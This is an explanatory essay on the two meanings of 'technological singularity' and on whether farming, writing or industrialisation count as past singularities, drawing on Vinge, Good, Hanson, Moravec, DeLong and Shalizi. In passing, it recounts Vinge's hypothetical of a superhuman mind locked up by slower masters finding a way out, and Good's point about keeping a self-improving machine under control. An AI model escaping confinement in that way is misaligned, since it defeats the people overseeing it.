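# Two Meanings of "Technological Singularity", and the Claim That Singularities Have Happened Before

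## Where the term came from and how its two meanings differ

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology changes human life so deeply that people living before it could not understand what comes after. Most writers use the phrase for a single future event, the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one, usually a computer that can improve its own design. For them, asking whether a singularity has happened before misunderstands the term. Others use it for any technology that changes society beyond what earlier people could understand. In this wider sense, there may be several singularities, and some may have already happened. The start of farming, more than ten thousand years ago, and the invention of writing, a little over five thousand years ago, are both candidates.

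### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. Essential singularities are worse. Near one, a function approaches neither a finite limit nor infinity, and in any region around the point, however small, it takes every complex number as a value, with at most one exception.

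As a metaphor for history, a mathematical singularity is a point where the rule for extending a curve stops giving answers. This doesn't imply that anything ends there. The function 1/x is undefined at zero but well behaved on either side, even though you can't get from one side to the other by following the curve.

In physics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. By the most widely accepted test, spacetime is singular if it contains a path that stops short, so that a traveller on it would "run out of world" after a finite time. A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light, and it typically has a singularity at its centre. The metaphor therefore suggests both an edge where the known world ends and a barrier that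 keeps those outside from learning what happens beyond it.

Many physicists, though, take singularities as a sign that general relativity, the theory that predicts them, fails there. If so, a singularity is a gap in the theory, and someone with a better theory might be able to explain what happens there. The historical use of the word raises the same doubt, since an event that baffles one observer may make sense to another.

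### From Ulam's article to Vinge's column

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress is in Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, had died in February 1957, and Ulam had been his friend for twenty-five years. Ulam recalls von Neumann's fear that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then describes a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

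Ulam does not mention machine intelligence in that sentence, although von Neumann spent much of his last decade on computing and a theory of automata, and Ulam discusses both elsewhere in the article. Strictly, the sentence is not about understanding either. Ulam writes that human affairs could not go on as before, but not whether people of the 1950s could have understood what replaced them. It would be unwise to rely heavily on his exact wording, because he was paraphrasing a conversation with a friend, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the article as "written in haste". Whether he was coining a term at all is also disputed.

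The British statistician Irving John Good introduced machine intelligence to the idea, though he did not use the word "singularity". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good (1962) had made a similar argument that started with a much less intelligent machine. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times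 the money they could probably build one with that of a baby, and then of "the baby Newton". They could teach this machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then advance rapidly.

Good speculated about the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine rather than declaring the future unknowable. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though "the sign is uncertain", and considered both that it might help humanity survive indefinitely and that it might make humanity redundant. He declined to guess only about the engineering, because ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Nikola Danaylov notes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) that Good never used the word "singularity".

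Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its entry *Singularity*. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and human history will then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

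Vinge later said that the phrase "technological singularity" had come up on a panel in 1982, and he told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that von Neumann's notion "was not quite the same thing". Vinge understood von Neumann to mean progress so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. For Vinge, the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Vinge's account is fair about the difference in cause, but it adds the word "unknowable", which is not in Ulam's sentence.

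The term soon took on a broader meaning as well. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), one of the later examples in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character credits the idea to Vinge and describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. The character does not mention greater-than-human intelligence. The dictionary covers both uses in one definition: the point at which "technological innovation radically transforms society", and especially the point at which artificial general intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

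### The two senses as definitions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of the term. The loose sense covers ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The core sense, in Chalmers's view, is Good's intelligence explosion. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence actually go to infinity, which makes the mathematical metaphor literal. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits forbid this, and hardly anybody who predicts a singularity assumes infinite speed or intelligence.

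The loose and core senses lie close to the two meanings that matter most for claims about the past. Stated as definitions:

> **The Singularity** (transhumanist sense): one future event, the creation by technology of greater-than-human intelligence, and what follows from it.

> **A singularity** (general sense): any technological change after which society would be incomprehensible to those who lived before it.

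Transhumanism is the movement that holds that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its members took up Vinge's idea early. They were well represented in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 symposium, and Max More and Natasha Vita-More later reprinted Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013) in *The Transhumanist Reader*. The idea suits the movement because Vinge's greater intelligence need not be a separate machine, and could also be people made superhuman by computers or biology. This sense is called transhumanist because it is mainly used within the movement, but people can use it without sharing the movement's hopes. The event need not be good to meet the definition, and Vinge thought it could lead to human extinction.

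Writers usually say "the Singularity", with a capital, when they mean an event that happens once, like the Reformation, and "a singularity" or "singularities", in lower case, when they mean a kind of event. Vinge moved from "a kind of singularity" in 1983 to "the Singularity" in a 1993 essay. A capital is only a hint about a writer's meaning, because not everyone follows this convention. Chalmers, for example, writes the core sense in lower case.

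The start of farming was not a singularity in the transhumanist sense, since it created no mind greater than a human one. It is a candidate in the general sense, because it led in time to granaries, landlords, taxes and cities, which a forager arguably could not have understood. A forager whose neighbours had begun to tend a few plots would have had little trouble understanding the change, unlike one carried forward several thousand years into a walled city. The general definition refers to "those who lived before" without specifying how long before the change they lived or how long after it they see the results.

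The invention of writing gives much the same result, with one complication. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarks that every improvement in people's ability to reach and pass on information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, and writing is surely such an improvement. But a scribe with a clay tablet is a better-equipped human, and Vinge reserved "singularity" for the superhuman, so writing still doesn't qualify in the transhumanist sense. It is again a candidate in the general sense, because a society that runs on contracts, written law and the writings of the dead might be opaque to people who had only ever known speech.

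A machine that outthinks people reverses the pattern, because it meets the transhumanist definition whatever society looks like afterwards. It would probably meet the general definition too, but it might not: the machine might never leave the laboratory, or might run hospitals and power grids in ways that people understand well enough. A contributor to the 1998 symposium asked what we should say if progress turns vertical and superintelligence (an intellect well beyond the best human minds in practically every field) arrives, but the world afterwards proves predictable. Was there no singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge got wrong? The contributor called this "a purely verbal question" but still wanted it cleared up so that people would stop talking past each other. Under the definitions above, the Singularity in the transhumanist sense happened, but if people could also make sense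 of the new society, there was no singularity in the general sense.

### What "incomprehensible" can mean

The general definition rests on one word, and people use that word for quite different conditions.

- Something may be *unforeseeable*: nobody could have predicted it in advance. The score of next Saturday's football match is like this, and everyone understands it the moment the whistle blows.
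- Something may be *unfamiliar*: strange, but learnable. A visitor who has never seen cricket finds the first afternoon baffling and by the end of the summer has opinions about the umpiring.
- Something may be *beyond capacity*: that kind of mind cannot learn it at all. A dog in the back seat does not know what car insurance is, and no patience on the owner's part will help. Vinge's own example is a dog's mind running at very high speed, which even after a thousand years would presumably not arrive at any human insight.

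These come in order of severity, but a thing can be beyond capacity and still foreseeable. A dog can expect dinner at six without being able to understand why it comes then. A thing can also be unforeseeable but within capacity, as chess shows. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to sum up the strong form of Vinge's view: to know where Deep Blue would move, one would have to play at its level. A weaker player therefore can't foresee the moves, but they aren't beyond capacity, since a decent club player can often see afterwards why a move was strong. The same player could have predicted that Deep Blue would win without seeing any of its moves.

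Vinge's column does not distinguish what is hard to foresee from what no human could ever learn. The writers' difficulty with stories set a century ahead is of the first kind, while the black hole, and a world that passes "far beyond our understanding", suggest the second. The economist Robin Hanson attacked the stronger claim in the 1998 symposium. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas even very strange things can be explained to a creature with general language, and groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than ending at a wall. The contributor who had asked the verbal question conceded a little more to Vinge, saying that people might predict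 a good deal about a later world in the abstract and still have no idea what living in it would feel like.

The number of past singularities depends largely on how strictly the term is defined. If a change only has to be unforeseeable, the telephone and the car could count alongside farming, and "singularity" means little more than "important invention". If the change has to be beyond the ability of earlier people to understand, farming counts only if a forager who spent several years in a farming town with a patient teacher would still not have understood life there.

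## The view that the singularity is a single future event

Vinge argued that the Singularity would differ from every earlier invention because it would produce minds greater than human, whereas earlier inventions gave human minds something new to work with. By this standard, neither farming nor the telephone was a singularity, however strictly one reads "incomprehensible". He made the case in his 1993 essay and repeated it in talks and interviews for about two decades, with different examples but largely the same claim.

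### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He opens it by predicting a change as large as the first appearance of human beings. The cause, he writes, is "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He lists four ways this could happen. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

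Vinge was confident partly because any one of the four routes could produce superhuman intelligence. The first three need better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected one to succeed within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended as of late 2026.

He expected the change to be fast because greater intelligence speeds up problem-solving. Animals mostly adapt by natural selection, which tests each solution on living creatures over many generations. People can test a plan in their heads and drop it if it looks bad, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such tests much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". They could also work on making even better minds, as in Good's intelligence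 explosion.

Vinge had already put this idea into fiction in *Across Realtime*, which joins three stories from 1984–86. As the Long Now Foundation describes it, the characters have been cut off from time and return to find the rest of humanity gone. They work out that innovations that once took years had begun to arrive in months and then in days, until the record stops. They call the event the Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down and the new models needed are "beyond our intelligence".

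### Why "normal progress" does not count

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and then disagrees with it. He says von Neumann used the word "singularity" but seems to have been thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge argues that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

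A society with more technology than it can absorb comes close to the general sense of the term, in which change outruns people's understanding. Vinge allowed that this could happen but declined to call it a Singularity. He also doubted that it would go very far. He thought that progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s if nobody managed to automate the design of better hardware. People would probably see the result as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that without minds smarter than human, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand "probably isn't going to happen".

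The disagreement is therefore about facts as well as terminology. Vinge predicts that human minds alone won't produce change that human minds can't keep up with. If he is right, the only future event that could meet the strictest form of the general definition is the Singularity itself. But his reason is that computer hardware eventually becomes too complex for people to keep improving by hand. It is hard to see how that would apply to something nobody designed, like the spread of farming.

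Vinge kept to the narrow meaning as the word spread. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he said that "all sorts of apocalyptic visions" were circulating, but that his own was "very narrow". He held that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human will follow soon after. Nearly twenty years after the essay, he told John Moravec in *The Singularity and schools* that he was "still where I was". In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical metaphor as "a place where some regularity property is lost"; he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

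### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge's best-known argument that the Singularity is unlike any earlier invention appeared in a March 2012 *Wired* interview, which the magazine *Lightspeed* reprinted as *Vernor Vinge*. He said that if you brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him and he would catch up in "a day or two" and probably enjoy himself, but you could not explain it to a goldfish. Max More, in a tribute also called *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, quotes an earlier version in which Twain arrives in 1997 and the goldfish stays "permanently clueless". In *Superhuman Imagination*, a *Reason* interview from about 2007, the comparison is with a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

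Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Past inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but a person from before the invention could understand them once somebody explained.
2. No explanation could make the human world intelligible to a goldfish.
3. Minds greater than human would stand to people roughly as people stand to goldfish.
4. So no explanation could make a world shaped by such minds intelligible to people, and their arrival would differ in kind from every earlier invention.

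This argument is clearer than Vinge's 1983 column, which did not distinguish what is hard to foresee from what no human could ever learn. Here he first grants that inventions surprise people. Twain would find the present unfamiliar but would learn to understand it, which a goldfish could never do. If only changes that people are unable to understand count as singularities, the telephone and the car no longer qualify, as Vinge wants.

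The first premise covers all past technology, but the evidence for it is one imaginary visitor from about a century ago. Twain is also a much easier test than a visitor from the Palaeolithic would be. He died in 1910, had a telephone in his house, and lost a fortune backing a typesetting machine. He would need to hear about a great many new devices, but he would already know what a device, a company and a newspaper are.

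The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what "greater than human" means. Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. A *weakly* superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. He imagined one locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that it would eventually find a way out. It would still have human thoughts, though, and given time it could presumably explain them. The goldfish comparison fits only *strong* superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

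Vinge did offer a sketch, in which strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought even good and evil might not carry over, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. Readers can follow this strange picture, which gives some support to Hanson's reply that very strange things can be explained to creatures with language. But following a description of merged minds is far from understanding what those minds would do or why.

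In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes a 1998 symposium for which he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks on a transhumanist mailing list. In response to their criticisms, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that he found the new wording hard to object to.

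Vinge later returned to stronger language. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he called the post-singularity world "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", and in 2012 he called it "fundamentally unintelligible". The 1998 wording is easier to defend. It still describes a difference in kind from past inventions, but leaves open the possibility that people could understand some of what comes after.

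If the goldfish argument failed completely, the Singularity in the transhumanist sense could still happen, because it needs only the first claim. But the metaphor would no longer fit, since there would be no barrier to understanding for the word "singularity" to describe.

### The closest thing in the past

In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered what the singularity might be compared to. Under the heading of other radical changes, his slides list the printing press, agriculture and fire. Next come the idea in Ulam's article that progress might become incomprehensibly complex and rapid, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and the beginning of all life on Earth. Each comparison has a question mark, and only the rise of humankind has a comment, "Perhaps this is the closest analogy". Vinge therefore considered agriculture as a comparison but preferred the rise of humankind.

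Vinge faced a similar choice three years later in a conversation with Orban. He said that the rise of humans was "the most recent comparable event to the singularity". Orban brought up the invention of agriculture and said that animals had had no chance to adapt since then. Vinge put the change earlier, saying that "even before the invention of agriculture" people were learning new ways to hunt far faster than natural selection could have shaped an animal to do the same. Palaeolithic humans would have looked "preternaturally adaptable" to the animals around them.

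Vinge partly agrees with those who believe in past singularities, since he accepts that at least one earlier event resembles the Singularity closely enough to reason from. But that event was a change in minds. Palaeolithic hunters with stone tools are part of it because their way of thinking was new among animals. The start of farming is not a second case, because the first farmers had the same kind of mind as the people before them.

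The analogy is still loose. Human beings were not created "by technology", so their arrival does not meet the transhumanist definition as written. It also fits the general definition poorly, because those who could not understand the result were mostly other species, not earlier members of the same society. If it counts as a past singularity, it does so under a third description, the appearance by any means of a mind greater than those before it.

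The analogy also tells us little about how quickly a new kind of mind would appear. *What is the Singularity?*, a text discussed below, puts the evolution of modern humans from other primates at five million years. What looked fast to the animals was human behaviour once human minds existed. The analogy therefore supports the idea that a new kind of mind can transform its surroundings quickly once it exists. Vinge nevertheless used it to make a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than a hundred hours, seem possible. He told Orban that most of his friends thought this terribly unlikely, and that he himself found it very scary. In a 1998 message to the mailing list, Vinge had ranked one form of it as the most likely scenario, while calling it "really foolish" to bet.

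The same message contains an example that is harder to reconcile with a single future event. One of Vinge's routes to the Singularity is a network of computers and people that is collectively superhuman. By 1998 he had become interested in a version called Metaman, the science writer Gregory Stock's name for a superorganism made up of humanity and its technology. Vinge recalls that at the 1982 conference where he first used the term "singularity", someone in the audience "said he figured this version had happened centuries ago".

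Vinge mentions the remark in brackets and doesn't answer it. It deserves an answer because it supports the idea of a past singularity without relying on the general sense of the term. A city with courts, markets and libraries knows and does things that no single resident could. The 2005 slides call humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a group and its tools can count as a superhuman intelligence, then writing and printing look like steps in building one, and Vinge's distinction between minds and tools becomes less clear.

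Vinge's best reply is the stricter wording he gave Blaschke: beings "smarter than humans in every way we think of humans being smart and creative". No city or market passes that test, since a group may know more than any of its members and still be bad at things one person does easily, such as telling a joke or changing its mind. The requirement that a network "wake up" also makes it harder for any past society to qualify. But both conditions make it harder for the internet and its users to qualify in future, and Vinge wanted to keep that route to the singularity open.

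### The objection from riding the curve

Another objection came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who already had ideas similar to Vinge's when they met at the 1982 conference. As Vinge told the story to Orban, Moravec accepted the whole argument except the word "singularity". Moravec said that the transition would be smooth and perfectly intelligible to those taking part, and that he intended to "ride that curve".

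He argues that whether something is incomprehensible depends on the observer as well as on the thing itself. A person from 1982 dropped into a world of superhuman minds might be as lost as the goldfish. But if that person's intelligence rose along with everyone else's, they would never face a mind far above their own. Two of Vinge's four routes, closer links with computers and biological improvement, would raise people's intelligence in this way.

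Vinge mostly conceded the point. In 1998 he agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would see the change "more properly as a horizon", which recedes as one approaches it. In the 2012 interview he said that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to people who had amplified their intelligence. He told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility "may be a moot point" if we become smarter along the way.

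Vinge kept the word "singularity" anyway, for a good reason. "Horizon" sounded to him like the technological changes of the past, which people had absorbed through "the innate flexibility of the human mind". Twain could catch up with the twenty-first century using the brain he was born with, whereas Moravec would need a better brain to keep up with superhuman minds. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Vinge's distinction between past and future change, and if anything makes it clearer.

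Vinge argued in several interviews that a mind that kept growing would eventually stop being the same person. He told Kelly that someone who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble their present self about as much as they now resemble the fertilised egg they came from. When Kelly suggested that this sounded like birth, Vinge replied, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly." Vinge was discussing immortality, not answering Moravec, but his point also applies to Moravec's argument. If the being that understands the later world is no longer Moravec, then Moravec never came to understand it. Someone who thinks the transition would be smooth could reply that each small step preserves enough of the person for them to survive the whole change, and Vinge's example doesn't settle which view is right.

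Whether people can change along with the transition also depends on its speed. They would have time if it took years, and in 2005 Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. Nobody could keep up with a transition that took a hundred hours. Even a slow transition might include only part of the population, and Vinge found it unsettling to imagine one segment of society moving away from the rest. Moravec's objection would not apply to those who stayed behind.

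### The narrowest definition

Moravec accepted the event and rejected only its name, which suggests the simpler approach of defining the Singularity by the event, without reference to human understanding. *What is the Singularity?* (2010) opens with such a definition: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." This explainer appears to be the Singularity Institute's own, since it refers to a book chapter by Yudkowsky as "our" work. Yudkowsky helped to found the institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

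This definition doesn't require minds a million times faster than ours or machines that repeatedly redesign themselves, though people associate both with the word. The institute expected both, but as developments that would probably accompany or follow the Singularity. "One mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity," according to the explainer. This would be true even if the mind did nothing remarkable afterwards.

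Farming and writing also fail this test. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quotes an earlier statement that humanity is about to surpass an "upper limit on intelligence that has held since the rise of the human species". The explainer dates the last genuine improvement in intelligence to a hundred thousand years ago. Like Vinge, the institute allowed one precedent, long before farming began.

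Its argument about prediction differs from Vinge's, however. According to the explainer, people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, although human brains did not change in between. If people could not predict five centuries ahead while minds stayed the same, they have little hope of predicting what a better kind of mind will do. Apes, by comparison, made no forecasts of human civilisation at all.

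This argument is persuasive about forecasting, but it weakens the case for a single future event more than the Mark Twain story does. If a few centuries of ordinary progress already produce a world that people couldn't have predicted, then unpredictability is common in history and can't be what makes the Singularity special. Vinge avoids this problem by asking whether someone could understand the new world after an explanation. The institute has to rely on the size of the gap between the old world and the new one, or on its definition of the Singularity, which doesn't mention prediction.

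The explainer is more useful on why a modest improvement in a mind might matter so much. It says that humans have brains three times as large as those of chimpanzees and prefrontal areas six times as large, though the two species' DNA is 98.4 per cent similar. It estimates that at most twelve million bytes of extra genetic "software" separate them. This is a crude measure, since genes don't work like lines of code and changes of the same size can matter a great deal or not at all. But the comparison lends some support to Vinge's third premise, because a small physical difference between two kinds of mind could still produce a very wide gap in understanding.

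The one-line definition is easier to apply than the general sense because it doesn't require asking anyone whether they understand the new society. But it depends heavily on what "smarter" means. If surpassing people at one task were enough, the Singularity would have happened in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the best human chess player. Vinge's "in every way" excludes Deep Blue, but it might also exclude a machine that surpassed people at science and engineering but remained poor at comedy. The institute's phrase, "significantly beyond the humanly possible level", leaves unclear which abilities must exceed that level.

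Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, eventually gave up on the word "singularity". He writes on his website that the term had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute began and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He advises forgetting the word and focusing on the issue, which is that human beings have been the smartest minds around since the rise of *Homo sapiens* and technology may soon change that.

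## The view that singularities have happened before

If the Singularity is the creation of a better kind of mind, there has been at most one similar event in the past, the arrival of human beings. People who count more past singularities judge a technology by how much it changed life, whether or not it produced a new mind. By this measure, some very old technologies look at least as important as anything since. Robin Hanson bases his own count on growth rates, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he also writes that today's economy would bewilder a Roman merchant about as much as Rome's would have bewildered a caveman.

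### The argument from farming and writing

In steps, the argument is:

1. A singularity is a technological change after which society would be incomprehensible to those who lived before it.
2. Farming brought permanent settlement and property, and in time cities and states.
3. Writing brought law codes, accounts and knowledge stored outside anyone's head.
4. A Palaeolithic forager could have made sense of neither the world that farming produced nor the world that writing produced.
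5. So farming and writing were both singularities.

Step 1 is a definition, so people can decline to use it but can't disprove it. Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary history, and few historians would dispute their outline, though they disagree about how directly farming led to states. Almost all the doubt is about step 4, because nobody can ask a Palaeolithic forager and because the answer depends on whether a city has to be beyond the forager's capacity or only unfamiliar.

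The best case for step 4 concerns people more than objects. A forager could soon work out what a sickle was for, but would find it harder to work out how people in a city deal with one another. In a small band everyone knows everyone, and people keep track of alliances and quarrels by watching and gossiping. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that this method fails in a society of millions. Such a society needs what they call coarse-grainings, summaries that leave out most of the detail so that strangers can deal with each other. Prices and census categories are examples.

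Farrell and Shalizi write about modern societies, but the first cities had the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who owed barley to a temple store owed it to an office, and the debt remained when the official died. A forager who knew everything about forty people might not have understood how anyone could owe something to an office rather than a person.

The best case for counting writing as a past singularity is about memory. In Noahpinion's *The Third Magic*, the economist Noah Smith points out that animals make tools but don't collectively remember how to make them. People passed on such knowledge by word of mouth, which loses a lot, and later began to write it down. In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2025) says that language turned a band of about fifty people into an "anthology intelligence", in which whatever one member knew,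 the rest soon knew too. Writing, he says, then extended the group to potentially everyone, including the dead. A literate society can therefore act on knowledge that nobody alive carries in their head, and people who had known only speech would have had no reason to expect that.

The example of the forager doesn't show that writing was a singularity of its own, though, because a forager in a literate city might be bewildered by the city rather than by the writing. To show that, we need someone who was used to farms and rulers but not to written records.

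DeLong (2015), in *Today's economic history*, comes close to supplying one. He quotes the passage of the *Iliad* in which King Proetus wants Bellerophon dead but shrinks from killing him. Proetus scratches "many deadly signs on a folded tablet" and sends Bellerophon to deliver it to the king of Lycia, who is to arrange the death. DeLong takes the passage to show that writing was unnatural and un-human to Homer and his audience. They were familiar with farms and kings, so if the tablet seemed strange to them, it was because of the writing.

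But although writing is sinister in this passage, the audience had to understand that marks on a tablet can carry a message unknown to the man carrying it in order to follow the story. Writing was also well over two thousand years old by Homer's time, so we can't learn from his listeners what people with no idea of writing would have thought of it.

DeLong also once asked a twelve-year-old to explain the present to people from before farming by writing them a letter about her day. Fabius Maximus' *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future*, a blog post, reprints his account. The girl wrote one paragraph, in which she is dancing to an iPod when a friend turns up in the family minivan and asks whether her parents will let her see the film *Wedding Crashers*. She then refused to write more, saying that the task was impossible because "the Singularity is not in our future but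 in our past".

DeLong thought a forager would understand the dancing, friends, marriage and interfering parents. He was less sure about the wedding crasher, a very complicated idea for someone who has spent her whole life in a group of forty or so. But we could explain to her that some groups are so large that two families can hold a feast without knowing all the guests, so a stranger can eat well by letting each family think he belongs to the other. She might need the part about not knowing everyone repeated, but being able to explain the idea this way suggests that it is unfamiliar to her rather than beyond her ability to understand. DeLong doesn't say whether she would understand the iPod and the minivan, but these are products of industry, so her understanding of them would tell us little about farming.

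The same post includes a joke by Pat Mathews, set about nine thousand years ago. A shaman foresees a time when everybody can have all the meat, fat and sweet food they want, and the chief takes this for the Happy Hunting Grounds. The shaman says that people will consider it a terrible problem and go out of their way to eat leaves. The chief blames the mushrooms. He understands the prediction but can't believe that anyone would see plenty as a misfortune. If earlier people couldn't have understood something about later societies, it may have been later people's motives more than their tools.

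### Lists of past singularities

DeLong's post on Homer also lists past singularities. It describes humans in "biological equilibrium" as bands of about fifty, crossing the Horn of Africa with stone tools. Since then, he writes, "the language Singularity, the agriculture Singularity, the writing Singularity", and perhaps a fourth now under way, have changed human life in many ways "beyond all recognition". He argues that when people call something natural to humans, they usually mean that they grew up with it. This argument requires only that the changes were very large, and he doesn't ask whether people from before each change could have learned to understand the result.

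If "incomprehensible" means beyond capacity, language is the strongest item on DeLong's list, because you couldn't explain anything to a creature without language, whereas you could explain a granary to a forager. It is the only case where Vinge's goldfish comparison seems fair. But the human capacity for language is probably a product of biological evolution rather than an invented technology, so its emergence looks much like the precedent Vinge already accepted, the rise of humans among the animals.

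Fabius Maximus leaves out language and begins with fire, which gave people power over their environment. The next two are farming, which vastly expanded the food supply, and writing, which let knowledge build up over generations. A later Fabius Maximus post, *The next singularity will change everything* (2019), keeps all three and adds the industrial revolution as the most recent.

DeLong's own list also changed. In his 2025 post he counts five "magics": tools, language, writing, exchange (the trading of favours that grew into the market economy) and science. He expanded a list by Noah Smith, which contained only recorded knowledge and science, with AI as a possible third. DeLong leaves open whether AI will become a sixth.

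He says that all five were "genuinely world-changing", but farming is no longer among them, and he doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that, apart from tools, his magics are ways of finding things out, passing them on or working together, and farming is none of these. It changed how people lived, but less obviously how they think or cooperate.

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* also includes farming and writing but counts them as one event. It describes each great jump as a "1-2 punch", an advance in information followed by its physical effects. In this account, printing and science came before the industrial revolution, and writing and "proto-writing", such as cave pictures and tally marks, came before agriculture. But full writing arrived thousands of years after farming, so only proto-writing could have come first. The essay admits that there is no known way to measure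 how fast proto-writing grew.

### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi had put the singularity much later, and counted only one. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post of a few hundred words, he introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" and then states it without hedging. The Singularity has already happened, people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and it "was over by the close of 1918". He goes through the features of the Singularity in science fiction and ticks off each one:

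- Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses can't extrapolate it far.
- Human life changes in a massive and disorienting way, down to people's ecology, mentality and social organisation.
- The old constraints of space and time disappear. Shalizi gives no examples, but he could have cited the railway and the telegraph.
- People embrace a fusion of humanity and machines.
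- Vast, inhuman systems appear that process information and control people. Shalizi identifies these as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, which treat people "like straw dogs", including the people who make them up.
- These systems have an implacable drive to expand and to draw in more and more of the world.

Of these, the fusion with machines fits worst by the standard of Vinge's essay, since minding a loom did not improve a mill hand's mind and, if anything, harmed it. The disorienting change in daily life fits much better, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

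The item about markets and bureaucracies matters most, because they play the role that greater-than-human intelligence plays in Vinge's account. Shalizi writes that they never stop calculating but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His view is close to the remark from Vinge's audience in 1982 that the networked kind of singularity had happened centuries ago, but he leaves out the claim of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge would have said a Singularity requires.

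Shalizi also uses "the Singularity", capitalized, to mean a single event. He agrees with Vinge that there is only one but dates it differently, so he isn't adding industry to a series that already includes farming and writing. Both would meet few of the criteria on his checklist. Farming didn't make technology grow exponentially, abolish distance or join people to machines. Writing does better on bureaucracy, which depends on it, but technology continued to change slowly for thousands of years after writing appeared.

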